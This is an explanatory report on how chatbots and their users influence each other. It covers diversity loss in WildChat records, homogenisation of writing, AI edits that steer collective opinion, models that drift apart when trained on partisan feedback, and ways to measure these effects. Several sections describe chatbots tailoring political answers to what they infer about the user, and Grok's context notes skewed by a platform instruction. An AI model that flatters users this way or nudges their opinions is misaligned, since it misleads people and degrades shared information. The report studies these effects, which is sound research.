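In a tree of 1,000 concepts, a pair that meets at the root has an N/n of 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1, and a pair that meets at the top of a branch of 100 has an N/n of 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10. If half the pairs are of each kind, the average is 5.5. The base-10 logarithm of 5.5 is 0.74 and that of 1,000 is 3, so the score is 1 − 0.74 ÷ 3, or about 0.75.

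| Pairs that meet at the root | Pairs that meet inside the branch of 100 | Average N/n | Lineage diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 1 | 1.00 |
| Half | Half | 5.5 | 0.75 |
| A quarter | Three quarters | 7.75 | 0.70 |
| None | All | 10 | 0.67 |

This score counts a shift from baptism to communion as smaller than one from baptism to income tax, which a simple count of subjects does not. But it is very sensitive to repetition. If 1% of pairs in the same tree consisted of the same concept twice and all the others met at the root, the average N/n would be about 11 and the score would be 0.65, lower than if every pair fell inside the branch of 100.

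Some WildChat users connected software to the site and sent the same prompt repeatedly. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that shared their first 75 characters with more than 75 others, but this filter would have missed a prompt that someone sent 50 times. When they put the automated conversations back, the support for both hypotheses became stronger, so automated traffic pushes the results in the predicted direction without anyone changing their mind.

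For their main measure, they also kept only the 2.5% of concepts that GPT-4o-mini judged most value-laden, meaning related to morality, politics or religion. Lock-in would be most worrying on these subjects.

### What the records showed

| Test on value-laden concepts | Direction of diversity | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Trend over the year, GPT-4 | Down | Below 0.05 |
| Trend over the year, GPT-3.5 | Up | Below 0.05 |
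| Bend at the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 | Down | Below 0.05 |
| Bend at the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 | Down | Below 0.05 |
| Bend at the January 2024 version of GPT-4 | Down | Below 0.05 |
| Change within heavy users after each new version | Down | 0.07 |

The year's trends give the first hypothesis mixed support. People's messages to GPT-4 became less diverse, but those to GPT-3.5 became more diverse. The GPT-3.5 result also depends on the measure and the data included. Diversity fell on an alternative score that the researchers had developed earlier, and lineage diversity fell when they included all concepts and the automated traffic. The two models' trends may differ because people moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, which could narrow the range of messages to one and widen it for the other while the total stayed the same. Qiu and colleagues doubt that this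 explains the large gap on value-laden subjects.

The second hypothesis had more support, with a downward bend at all three version changes. A bend is a change of slope, so the downward bends for GPT-3.5 are compatible with its rising trend. If diversity rose by 3 points a month before June, by 2 until January and by 1 after that, it would bend downwards twice and still end the year higher than it started. In their abstract, Qiu and colleagues describe "sudden but sustained drops in diversity", which is a stronger claim than the kink test can support by itself.

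They also ran regressions on the most active 1% of users to check whether individual users had changed. These covered between 181 and 272 people, depending on the measure, and controlled for the user, date, language, conversation length and GPT-4 suspension. The regressions estimated how much a person's diversity differed for each version change that had already happened. The next table shows these estimates beside the least consistent of the three bends.

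| Measure | Bend at the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 | Change within users |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity, value-laden | Down (p < 0.05) | Down (p = 0.07) |
| Lineage diversity, all conversations | Down (p < 0.05) | Down (p = 0.50) |
| Lineage diversity, automated traffic removed | Down (p = 0.15) | Down (p = 0.35) |
| Depth diversity, value-laden | Down (p = 0.41) | Down (p = 0.98) |
| Topic entropy, value-laden | Up (p = 0.06) | Down (p = 0.04) |
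| Jaccard distance, value-laden | Down (p = 0.63) | Down (p = 0.03) |

(Depth diversity is the earlier score, based on how high in the tree two concepts meet. Topic entropy rises when messages are spread more evenly over more topics. Jaccard distance is the share of topics that two conversations don't have in common. If one covers religion and abortion and another religion and taxes, they share one topic of three, so the distance is two thirds.)

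All six estimates within users are negative, and two are statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than six separate confirmations, because all the estimates come from the same records and one is practically zero. Neither of the two significant estimates would pass the stricter threshold of 0.008 that suits a set of six tests. These regressions also test for a lower level after each change, while the kink test checks for a steeper decline. Qiu and colleagues describe the overall support for their second hypothesis as moderate, which seems fair for the pattern but seems to overstate the evidence for the explanation.

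In an earlier workshop abstract, Qiu and colleagues wrote that observations of falling diversity in ChatGPT usage data had prompted the study. If those observations came from WildChat, the study tested its hypothesis on the same data that led to it, and the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Had the new versions learned from users?

For the loop to explain a bend, the new version must have learned from people whom earlier versions had influenced. The GPT-3.5 versions can't have done this in pre-training. Microsoft's *gpt-35-turbo-16k* says the March 2023 version's training data ended in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI's *gpt-3.5-turbo-16k-0613* gives the same cutoff for a variant of the June 2023 version that accepts longer texts, and OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, gives it for the January 2024 version. Two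 of the three bends therefore occurred at versions whose pre-training text was no newer than their predecessors'.

That leaves preference learning, which can use recent ratings even when the model's knowledge is old. OpenAI may have trained each version on fresh feedback, but there is no public record of it. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* announced two improvements for the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, more accurate formatting and a fix for a text-encoding bug. Such announcements are rarely complete, so this one doesn't rule out new feedback data, but it gives no reason to expect a change in the model's answers about morality or politics.

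GPT-4 is a better candidate. Ai2, the research institute that publishes WildChat, notes that GPT-4's knowledge cutoff was also September 2021 for most of the collection period. In November 2023, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4 Turbo with a cutoff of April 2023, so its training data could include several months of text from after ChatGPT's release. The switch to that version would have been the most informative to test, but the suspension of GPT-4 ruled it out. The GPT-4 bend in the results comes from the next switch, between two previews of GPT-4 Turbo.

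Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI may never have trained on WildChat's own conversations, but argue that this doesn't matter as long as the site's users resemble ChatGPT's users in general. That resemblance is doubtful, because Ai2 describes the site's visitors as mostly developers and others connected to the IT sector. It also warns that anonymity may encourage conversations people would avoid on a service that requires an account. If visitors' interests changed differently from those of the public, OpenAI could have trained on its own users' conversations and still passed on few of the changes that began among WildChat's users.

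### Other explanations for the bends

A new version can also change what people ask for by behaving differently. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) lists following instructions, factual accuracy and refusals among the things the company tries to improve in each version. *WildChat* reports that toxic replies fell sharply after OpenAI's update of 27 June 2023. Someone who had been using the site to write violent stories might then have met more refusals and either left or turned to tamer subjects. The model would have changed the range of value-laden ideas in the records, even if it had learned nothing from its users. Such a change is evidence for the links from AI output to requests, but not for the link back to training.

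A kink test also can't easily separate the effect of the June version change from that of other events at almost the same time. The suspension of GPT-4 began in July 2023, so some of its users probably moved to GPT-3.5 within weeks of the version change and brought their own interests with them. Schools and universities in the northern hemisphere were breaking up for the summer, which may have reduced homework requests. The regressions within users account for the suspension, but they cover only a few hundred heavy users.

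The two remaining changes are not fully separate tests either. Both versions date from January 2024 and probably reached the site within weeks of each other, so one event early that year could have bent both trends. If unrelated events are as likely to bend a trend up as down, all three bends would be downward by chance one time in eight, or one time in four if the January versions count as one event.

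Changes in who used the site could also have moved the trends, as they did in the Copilot records. Karnam and colleagues found that nearly 95% of users in a later version of WildChat, with 4.8 million conversations, had only one conversation, so the users mostly change from one month to the next. What people used the site for changed too. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that requests to write text rose from 23% to 55% of tasks on the site before September 2024, while simple factual look-ups fell from 32% to 17%. A gradual shift like this should not produce a sudden bend in the trends, but an influx of new users might.

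### Each person's range and everyone's range

Two findings from other chat records don't contradict a loss of collective diversity, though they seem to, because each measures something else. ChatGPT users who donated their histories used it for a wider range of subjects over time, and WildChat users varied their wording again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

Suppose four people use a chatbot, one for chess, one for gardening, one for tax law and one for poetry. A year later, all four ask about health and money. Each person now asks about two subjects instead of one, but the group covers only two instead of four. The donors' histories show the first kind of change, and lineage diversity across all messages shows the second. Finding out whether the two changes happened together would require taking both measures on the same people.

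The result on wording is less direct evidence, because Zhu and colleagues compared only phrasing, and a person can ask about the same few ideas in many new ways. Their users also chose to switch models, whereas the site changed versions without users doing anything.

The findings on individual users in the same collection are harder to reconcile. In an exploratory analysis, Qiu and colleagues found that as users had more conversations, diversity tended to fall among heavy users and rise among light users. Hicke and Tomlinson found that light and moderately active WildChat users took up more kinds of tasks and subjects over time, but found no significant change among heavy users. The two analyses agree about light users. They may differ on heavy users because Hicke and Tomlinson used broad categories, sorting conversations into nine purposes and 30 subject areas. Someone who once asked about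 many political ideas and now asks about one would still count as interested in law and politics.

Selection complicates all of these comparisons. Qiu and colleagues suspect that people who find the chatbot's answers repetitive or unhelpful use it less, so low diversity could cause light use as well as result from heavy use.

### Newer records

No published study appears to have repeated the kink test on later data. The larger WildChat collection, which runs to July 2025, is the obvious dataset to try. But Hicke and Tomlinson ended their main analysis at September 2024 because automated prompts for tasks such as translation caused huge spikes in the number of conversations after that date. Such prompts would be especially likely to distort measurements of lineage diversity.

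*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which draws on WildChat, found that the popularity of different subjects changed substantially over time, and that conversations about health or tutoring averaged 3.1 turns, compared with 1.4 for translation. A change in subjects therefore changes how much the average conversation adds to the record, and a new kink test would have to account for that. The study describes what people used the chatbot for and does not test whether the trend bent when versions changed.

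The age of the data matters more here than in most studies of chatbot use, because the way chatbot use feeds back into training has changed. The GPT-3.5 versions in the test learned from text that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. Developers can now train on a web that contains far more AI writing, and on years of ratings from people who use chatbots every week. Even if the loop was too weak to change the trend in 2023, it could be stronger today.

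## Does the loop make people more alike or drive them apart?

The WildChat test measured whether variety fell among users of one website. But people use different chatbots, and each may learn from a different audience. The loop could therefore make everyone more alike, or it could make people more like others who use the same AI and less like everyone else.

### A few models for many people

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that the loop makes people more alike, because millions of them now use a few companies' models to write, find ideas and solve problems. A thousand people writing wedding speeches would once have drawn on different memories, books and friends. If they all ask the same chatbot, they start from similar suggestions. Developers may then train the next model on what these people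 write, which gives it less variety to learn from. A later version of the paper appeared as an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in March 2026.

Sourati and colleagues expect this to affect language, perspective and reasoning. In one experiment they cite, Indians who used AI suggestions to write about topics such as food produced essays more like those of Americans, with fewer details of local rituals and symbols. They also worry that people will come to see models' step-by-step explanations as the only proper way to reason. In The Brighter Side's *AI chatbots are standardizing how people speak, write, and think*, Sourati says that people who never use a chatbot may feel pressure to conform if everyone around them writes and thinks in a certain way.

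The weakest step in the argument is Sourati and colleagues' claim that next-word prediction partly causes the loss of variety because it favours likely continuations. In Hardt's ideal case, a model keeps the proportions in its training text, so prediction alone removes no variety. Variety disappears if the chatbot always gives the most likely answer. For example, if 60% of wedding speeches open with thanks and 40% with a joke, every speech it writes will open with thanks. Preference learning is a more convincing cause, and Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces variety in style.

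Rewriting by AI makes style more uniform. In a study of more than 880,000 texts, Sourati and colleagues had three models rewrite thousands of human texts. Variation in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The rewrites mostly kept the original meaning, with similarity scores above 0.95 in 87% of cases. The accuracy of inferring an author's personal characteristics from the text also fell, by six percentage points on average.

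Ideas can also converge when AI supplies them. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories along chains of contributors who planned, wrote, reviewed and revised them. Some chains were all human, some were all AI, and others had a person in one role. The experiment involved 333 people and produced 427 stories, counting each draft and revision separately. Independent raters judged creativity, and the researchers measured diversity by how much stories from the same prompt differed in meaning.

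Stories were more creative but less diverse when AI handled every stage of the writing than when people handled every stage. Having a person plan the story increased diversity without lowering creativity, and the increase lasted through the later AI stages. Having a person revise the story also increased diversity but made it less creative, while human writers and reviewers had much less effect on diversity. The AI tended to keep and elaborate what it received, while people more often cut or transformed it. An unusual plan could therefore last through several rounds of AI editing, but later AI stages were also unlikely to move far from a plan written by AI.

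These experiments measure variety in texts. They don't show whether the same people would have fewer ideas, or more similar ones, the next time they wrote without AI. Some convergence is useful. According to The Brighter Side, the opinion paper acknowledges that standard language can make communication easier and sometimes reduce bias against people who write in a non-standard dialect.

### How a small bias can spread

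AI can also change opinions by altering the messages people send each other. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models from five families to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the original meaning. They then used classifiers to rate each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The models nudged posts in favour of gun control and against atheism, for example. Different families mostly had similar biases, perhaps because they were trained on much the same web text.

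To see what happens when people respond to edited posts, the researchers adapted a standard model of how opinions spread. In each round, everyone updates their opinion:

new opinion = s × original opinion + (1 − s) × average opinion in the posts they read

Here s is stubbornness, the weight a person gives to the opinion they started with. The AI edits each post before others read it:

opinion in the edited post = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × ν

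The AI pulls every post towards the value ν, and a lower m means a stronger pull. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who never changes their mind.

Suppose people's average opinion on nuclear power is 0.40, and the AI pulls posts 10% of the way towards 0.80. A post at 0.40 then reads like 0.44, a bias of 0.04. Readers move a little towards it, their next posts start from a slightly higher point, and the AI raises those as well. If everyone is equally stubborn and friends influence each other equally, the average settles as follows:

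| Stubbornness | Loop gain | Final average opinion | Total shift compared with the first bias of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.425 | 0.6 times |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.476 | 1.9 times |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.589 | 4.7 times |

The gain is below 1 in every row, but the total shift can exceed the initial bias because the AI applies that bias again in every round. The network dampens the bias when users are stubborn. When they are very open-minded, a group that mostly opposed nuclear power ends up in favour of it on average.

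Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated opinions on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using the edits they had measured. When 60% of users had AI edit their posts, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the AI's one-off bias, the largest ratio across many settings. The simulation assumes that these users let the AI edit every post and publish whatever it writes. The AI never changes, so the amplification comes from people influencing each other rather than from retraining.

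A platform can change the direction of the bias. The researchers recreated X's "Explain this post" feature, in which the chatbot Grok adds context to a post, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion from 2016. For posts against abortion, most of Grok's claims supported the post and 4% opposed it, compared with 35% and 10% for posts in favour of abortion rights. Much of the imbalance came from X's one-line instruction to Grok to challenge mainstream narratives. Without that line, the remaining bias was not statistically significant.

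If platforms choose to pull posts in different directions, the process that makes each platform's users more alike can also separate them from users of other platforms. For example, suppose two groups both start at 0.50, with a stubbornness of 0.3. If one group's AI pulls posts 10% of the way towards 0.80 and the other's pulls them 10% of the way towards 0.20, the groups' averages settle at about 0.56 and 0.44.

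### When different audiences train different models

Törnberg and colleagues describe how AI models could drift apart without any company intending it. Their "centrifugal alignment spiral" has three conditions:

1. People with different politics choose different models.
2. Each model learns from its own users' feedback, which makes the models differ politically.
3. Users notice the differences and sort themselves further.

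Evidence for the first condition comes from a companion experiment led by Michael Heseltine, in which 1,884 US participants evaluated outputs from four AI systems and later chose one for a task that rewarded accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The partisan gap was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the later one, so rewarding accuracy did not remove it.

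Seventy-one percent of participants returned to a model they had previously preferred, compared with the 25% expected if they had picked among four at random. The paper's figures imply repeat rates of about 77% for participants who saw brand names and 65% for those who saw neutral labels, so brand loyalty can't be the only reason. People may have returned to the model that gave better answers.

For the second condition, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback. One model in each pair had an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other had the reverse. The training worked like this:

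1. The model wrote eight answers to each of 500 multiple-choice survey questions on which the parties disagreed.
2. Fifty simulated users compared the answers to each question. Each preferred the option with the most support in their party and rejected the one with the least.
3. Preference learning made the preferred answers more likely.

The researchers then tested each pair on 160 new questions with large partisan gaps. They repeated the whole procedure five times for each of three model families and also tried a gentler form of training on two of those families.

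| Model family | Different answers after main training | Different answers after gentler training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | – |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% |

In all 15 runs of the main training, the model with mostly Democratic feedback gave answers that were, on average, more popular among Democrats than its partner's. Some differences also carried over to new subjects. When the researchers removed all questions on one subject, such as foreign policy, from the training, the Qwen models still differed on about 40% of questions about that subject. The effect was less consistent in the other two model families.

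The test was deliberately strong, with simulated users who exaggerated partisan disagreement. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans prefer answer A to answer B. A real audience that was 90% Democratic would prefer A only 54% of the time. In the experiment, every simulated Democrat chose A and every simulated Republican chose B, so the feedback to the model favored A 90% of the time. The results show that partisan feedback can separate models, but the 12% to 41% range does not estimate how far commercial chatbots would drift.

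### What keeps the spiral going

To see what happens when sorting and training repeat, Törnberg and colleagues built an agent-based model, a simulation of many individuals who follow simple rules. It has 5,000 users and four AI models on a political scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The users form two equal groups centred at −0.4 and 0.4, and the models start near the centre with small random differences. Each of 100 rounds has three steps:

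1. Every user chooses a model, with better odds for those closer to their own politics.
2. Each model moves 5% of the way towards the average feedback of its users.
3. A correction pulls the model back towards the centre by 1% of its previous position.

A model positioned at 0.05 whose users average 0.20 moves to 0.057. This shift makes it slightly more attractive to right-leaning users, whose feedback then moves it further. In the simulations, the models moved further apart and their audiences separated. Each model's final position depended largely on small initial differences, with a correlation of 0.974 between initial and final positions.

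The researchers then changed one part at a time to find out what caused the divergence:

| Change to the simulation | Effect on divergence |
|---|---|
| Shuffle feedback among users before the models learn from it | Largely disappears |
| Train every model on the average feedback of all users | Largely disappears |
| Raise the correction towards the centre from 1% to 5% | Shrinks |
| Make users more likely to return to their last model | Grows |

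Shuffling is the most informative of these controls. Users still choose models by their politics, and the total feedback stays the same, but a model no longer learns from the people who chose it. This removed most of the divergence, so sorting by itself doesn't drive the models apart.

Pooling feedback had the same effect on real language models. In a test with a smaller version of Qwen, the researchers replaced more and more of each partisan audience with simulated users drawn from the whole population:

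| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions the two models answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

They ran each condition only once. A separate run with the same settings and no pooling gave 26.9% instead of 31.9%, which suggests that individual figures could be off by several points, but the fall to 3.8% is far larger than that. The final figure also roughly shows how much two models differ by chance, since both had learned from the same population by then.

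Whether the spiral starts depends on how strongly people respond to political differences between models. The choice experiment can't determine this, because its 19.9-point partisan gap could reflect a strong reaction to tiny differences or a mild reaction to larger ones. Under the two assumptions Törnberg and colleagues use, users' sensitivity is about 4 if they see the models as close together and about 2 if they see them as twice as far apart. Under the simulation's rules, each round would multiply small differences by about 1.02 at a sensitivity of 4 and by about 0.98 at 2, so they would grow in the first case and fade in the second. The main simulation uses 4, which is near the top of the plausible range.

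### Would users notice the difference?

The third condition is the untested one. Törnberg and colleagues show that people sort among existing products, which differ in brand, owner and reputation as well as in their answers. They did not test whether the differences that training produced would lead people to sort. Even if two models disagreed on 40% of highly partisan questions, someone who mostly asked for recipes or help with spreadsheets might never find out.

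People do tend to choose chatbots that match their politics when the difference is obvious. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) offered 293 US adults a choice of two fact-checking chatbots. One listed sources such as The Guardian and MSNBC, the other sources such as Fox News and Breitbart. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The researchers note that Republicans on X also tend to choose Grok over Perplexity, a rival chatbot, for fact-checks.

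People who choose different chatbots can still end up with the same facts. In another experiment, He and colleagues had 412 people use both bots. Trust in true headlines rose by 0.93 points on a five-point scale when a bot correctly called them true, and trust in false ones fell by 0.78 when a bot correctly called them false. The bots changed people's trust even when the bot's politics differed from the user's. Both bots were right most of the time, partly because the researchers had told them to consult fact-checking sites. When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by 0.96 points. Choosing different chatbots would therefore do more harm if the chatbots made different mistakes.

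The political gap between commercial models depends on how they are tested. When a research studio required models to choose a candidate in nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterms, Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The studio used the versions sold to software developers. The consumer apps declined to answer the same direct question, though simple changes to the prompt could get them to answer.

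The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes another test, which found more similarity. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro did so in 70%. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, but the main conclusion was that even chatbots marketed as "anti-woke" leaned left. Neither test shows that user feedback caused the differences. Grok's owner set out to make it less left-leaning, which would separate it from its rivals without any feedback loop.

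### One chatbot with different answers

Models don't have to drift apart for people to receive different political messages. A single model can tailor its answers to each user. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested six AI systems in 7,500 conversations with scripted users. Each user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a political question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Four systems handled abortion very differently:

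| System | Response to questions about abortion |
|---|---|
| GPT | Adapted its position to every kind of user |
| Grok | Sided with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers |
| Claude | Took a position with 35% of strong conservatives and almost no one else, without adapting it to them |
| Gemma | Declined to take a position with anyone |

All six systems agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so those that held back on abortion were able to adapt to users' views. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave every user the same position. Grok, the exception, went furthest in accommodating climate sceptics. It also carried its agreement over to gun control, which the user had not mentioned.

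An average score can miss this kind of tailoring. Timoneda found that Grok's average position stayed flat even though Grok 3 adapted to both liberals and conservatives on abortion and Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that a model may also tailor its answers on standard political questionnaires to the kind of person it infers is asking, so a left-leaning score partly reflects that inference.

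Personalisation could weaken the centrifugal spiral, because people with different politics would have less reason to leave a chatbot that agreed with each of them. But the chatbot could still divide them by giving each group different answers, and pooling everyone's feedback would not prevent this. If Democrats reward one answer and Republicans another, a model that can tell them apart may learn to give each group the answer it prefers. Törnberg and colleagues tested this by training models on balanced feedback that labelled each user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on 19% to 24% of new questions, while Qwen did so on 3% to 4%.

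In the earlier test with separate audiences, Qwen had diverged most and Mistral least. Some models may learn a general shift from political feedback, while others learn a rule about whom to agree with. The contrast could also be due to chance, since there was only one personalised run per model family.

### More alike within groups, further apart between them

Convergence and division can happen together because they concern different distances. One is how much people vary within an audience, and the other is how far apart the audiences are. In this invented example, two equal groups hold opinions on the same scale from −1 to 1:

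| | Typical distance from the group's average | Group averages | Overall variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.25 | −0.4 and 0.4 | 0.22 |
| One AI with the same answers for everyone | 0.15 | −0.3 and 0.3 | 0.11 |
| A different AI for each group | 0.15 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.27 |

(The typical distance is the standard deviation. The overall variance is its square plus the square of each group's distance from zero.)

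In the last row, people have become more like others in their group, yet the population as a whole is more divided. A single personalised AI model could produce the same figures. A researcher who studied only one group would find the same convergence in the second and third rows. Chat records from a single service have this limitation if most of the service's users come from one side.

The loop can also make people more alike in some traits and less alike in others. The models in Tsirtsis and colleagues' study had similar biases on most topics, and models from several companies make writing style more uniform. Democrats and Republicans who use different chatbots could therefore write more alike while their views on abortion move further apart.

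No study of the complete loop supports either outcome for opinions. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' simulation, people change their minds but the AI stays the same. In Törnberg and colleagues' simulation, the AI models change but every user keeps the same political position. It therefore shows how models and their audiences could separate, but not that anybody's views would become more extreme. If users also moved towards the model they had chosen, most would at first move towards the centre, where the models start, and their feedback would then push the models apart less.

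## How could the loop be measured properly?

In real use, people and models change at the same time, so a correlation between their changes can't show which influenced the other. A proper measurement has to show that a change at each stage of the loop causes a change at the next, and that breaking one link alters the eventual effect on the stage where the change began.

Suppose a chatbot offers a shopping list whenever it gives someone a recipe. If the loop spreads this habit, people who see the offer should later ask for shopping lists unprompted, and a model trained on their requests and ratings should give new users more lists. Even if both effects occur on a small scale, the habit could die out, for instance if recipes are a tiny part of the training data. Requests for lists and the model's use of them could also both increase for an outside reason, such as rising food prices. To test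 for this, researchers could hide the offers from half the users and train a separate model on each half's feedback. If both models produce equally many lists, the offers weren't the cause.

### What gets in the way

People whom AI hasn't influenced are hard to find, because even those who don't use chatbots read text written by AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) expect experiments on first-time users to become harder as non-users become rarer, so they took AI away from people who already used it.

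But removing an influence doesn't necessarily undo it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid users of the social network X to spend about seven weeks on either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one, assigned at random. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on made views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switching it off had no detectable effect on people who were used to it, even though that comparison had three times as many participants. This seems to be partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Someone who learned to ask for shopping lists because a chatbot offered them might likewise keep asking after the offers stop. So an experiment that removes an influence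 and finds no change can't rule out that the influence had an effect earlier.

Effects also spill over between groups. A participant whose chatbot makes suggestions may pass them on to a colleague whose chatbot doesn't, and a model that trains on everyone's data passes them on to everyone. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the distortion from shared training data "symbiosis bias". They found signs of it when a large recommender system promoted recent content in some countries and not in others. Comparison countries engaged more with the promoted content when their content overlapped more with that of the treated countries. Spillover like this can hide part of an effect. If a new version raises some measure from 10 to 14, and spillover raises the comparison group from 10 to 12, the measured difference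 is 2 when the true effect is 4.

Outsiders also can't see how commercial models learn. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) lists three obstacles for researchers who study social media: they can't change the platform, can't observe much of what happens on it, and don't know how it works inside, including what data its algorithms train on. All three apply to chatbots, and secrecy about training data also limited the kink test on WildChat. Researchers can avoid this problem by training an open-weight model themselves, but then they study a different system from the one most people use.

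Finally, researchers use AI to sort millions of conversations because there are too many for people to read, and its errors may differ between groups. Suppose 20% of requests in each of two groups ask for a plan, and the model correctly labels 90% of these. It also wrongly labels 5% of the other requests in one group as asking for a plan, and 10% in the other, perhaps because people there have picked up a chatbot's phrasing. The measured rates would then be 22% and 26%, although the true rates are the same. To catch this, people need to check a random sample from each group without knowing which group each conversation came from.

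### What each design can establish

| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised change to an assistant | Whether the AI's behaviour changes what people think or ask for | Whether later models learn from the change |
| Browser extension that alters answers | The same, on chatbots people already use | Effects of use in phone apps, and whether later models change |
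| Staggered release by a developer | Effects on real users over months, possibly including retraining | The size of the effect, if the groups' data mix |
| Data donation | How a person's requests change over years | What caused the change |
| Transmission chain | Whether a change lasts through several rounds | Whether it would last outside a short task |
| Withdrawal | What continued use does to established users | Effects that remain after people stop |

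Randomly assigning people to different versions of an assistant gives the clearest evidence that AI changes them, provided there is a comparison group. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier sessions, another knew the person's answers to a survey, and a third had no personal information. People changed their views of how competent, useful and close to them the AI was over the five days, but mostly through repeated use, whichever version they had. Without the third group, the researchers might have attributed these changes to personalisation.

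The dose also matters. Kirk and colleagues varied how warm an AI was and found that moderately warm versions appealed to people more than the cold ones or the warmest. Comparing only the two extremes would not have shown this. They also had a separate group of 1,506 people use the AI once and answer questions a month later, which helps distinguish the effect of four weeks' use from the effect of time passing.

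A browser extension lets outsiders run experiments on a commercial service without the company's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an extension that reordered posts on X for 1,256 people over ten days. Moving hostile and antidemocratic posts up or down changed how people felt about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. A similar extension could delete the suggestion at the end of each ChatGPT reply before the user saw it. The suggestion would stay in the model's context, though, and could still affect later replies.

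Extensions can also collect better feedback. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one that asks people to rate a conversation straight away and again after a related event, such as an email confirming a booking. In a two-week test with eight people, when participants changed their trust ratings, they usually lowered them. With so few people, this is at most a hint that a model trained on immediate ratings might learn something different from one trained on later ratings.

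Live services sometimes randomise what users see for their own reasons. On compar:IA, a French government website, visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. When a prompt repeated an earlier one, the site randomly gave the visitor either a new answer that appeared gradually or a stored answer that appeared all at once. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found that the same text won 57% of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Ratings therefore depend on how an answer is delivered as well as what it says, so any test of the loop has to deliver answers at the same pace to everyone.

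Developers could learn the most from a staggered release, in which a new version reaches different places at different times in random order. A single event that coincides with a release date can mislead the kink test, but other events are unlikely to match a whole random sequence of dates. The delay between places has to be longer than a training cycle so that a successor can be trained on data from the early group, and each group's successor has to be trained only on that group's data.

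Brennan and colleagues compared ways of keeping the data apart. A company can randomise individual users and train each model only on its own group's data, but each model then has less data and may get worse. If the groups are unequal in size, one model may get worse than the other. The company can instead randomise clusters of similar users, which limits the leak if people mostly resemble others in their own cluster. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes weighting the training data instead of splitting it. Each model then trains on both groups' data but gives less weight to examples that its own group would probably not have produced.

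Donated histories are most useful when combined with another design. If researchers randomly assigned donors like those Karnam and colleagues studied to different assistants, the histories would show what each person asked for before the experiment.

### The deactivation trial

Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 US adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. The one-day break made the comparison fairer than no break would have, because both groups had agreed to stop and knew they were in the same kind of study. A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which would reveal use on a phone.

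Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). The 14-day group also reported seeing more people in person, but the groups did not differ significantly in how long they worked. When asked how their social lives had changed, 7.7% described turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI.

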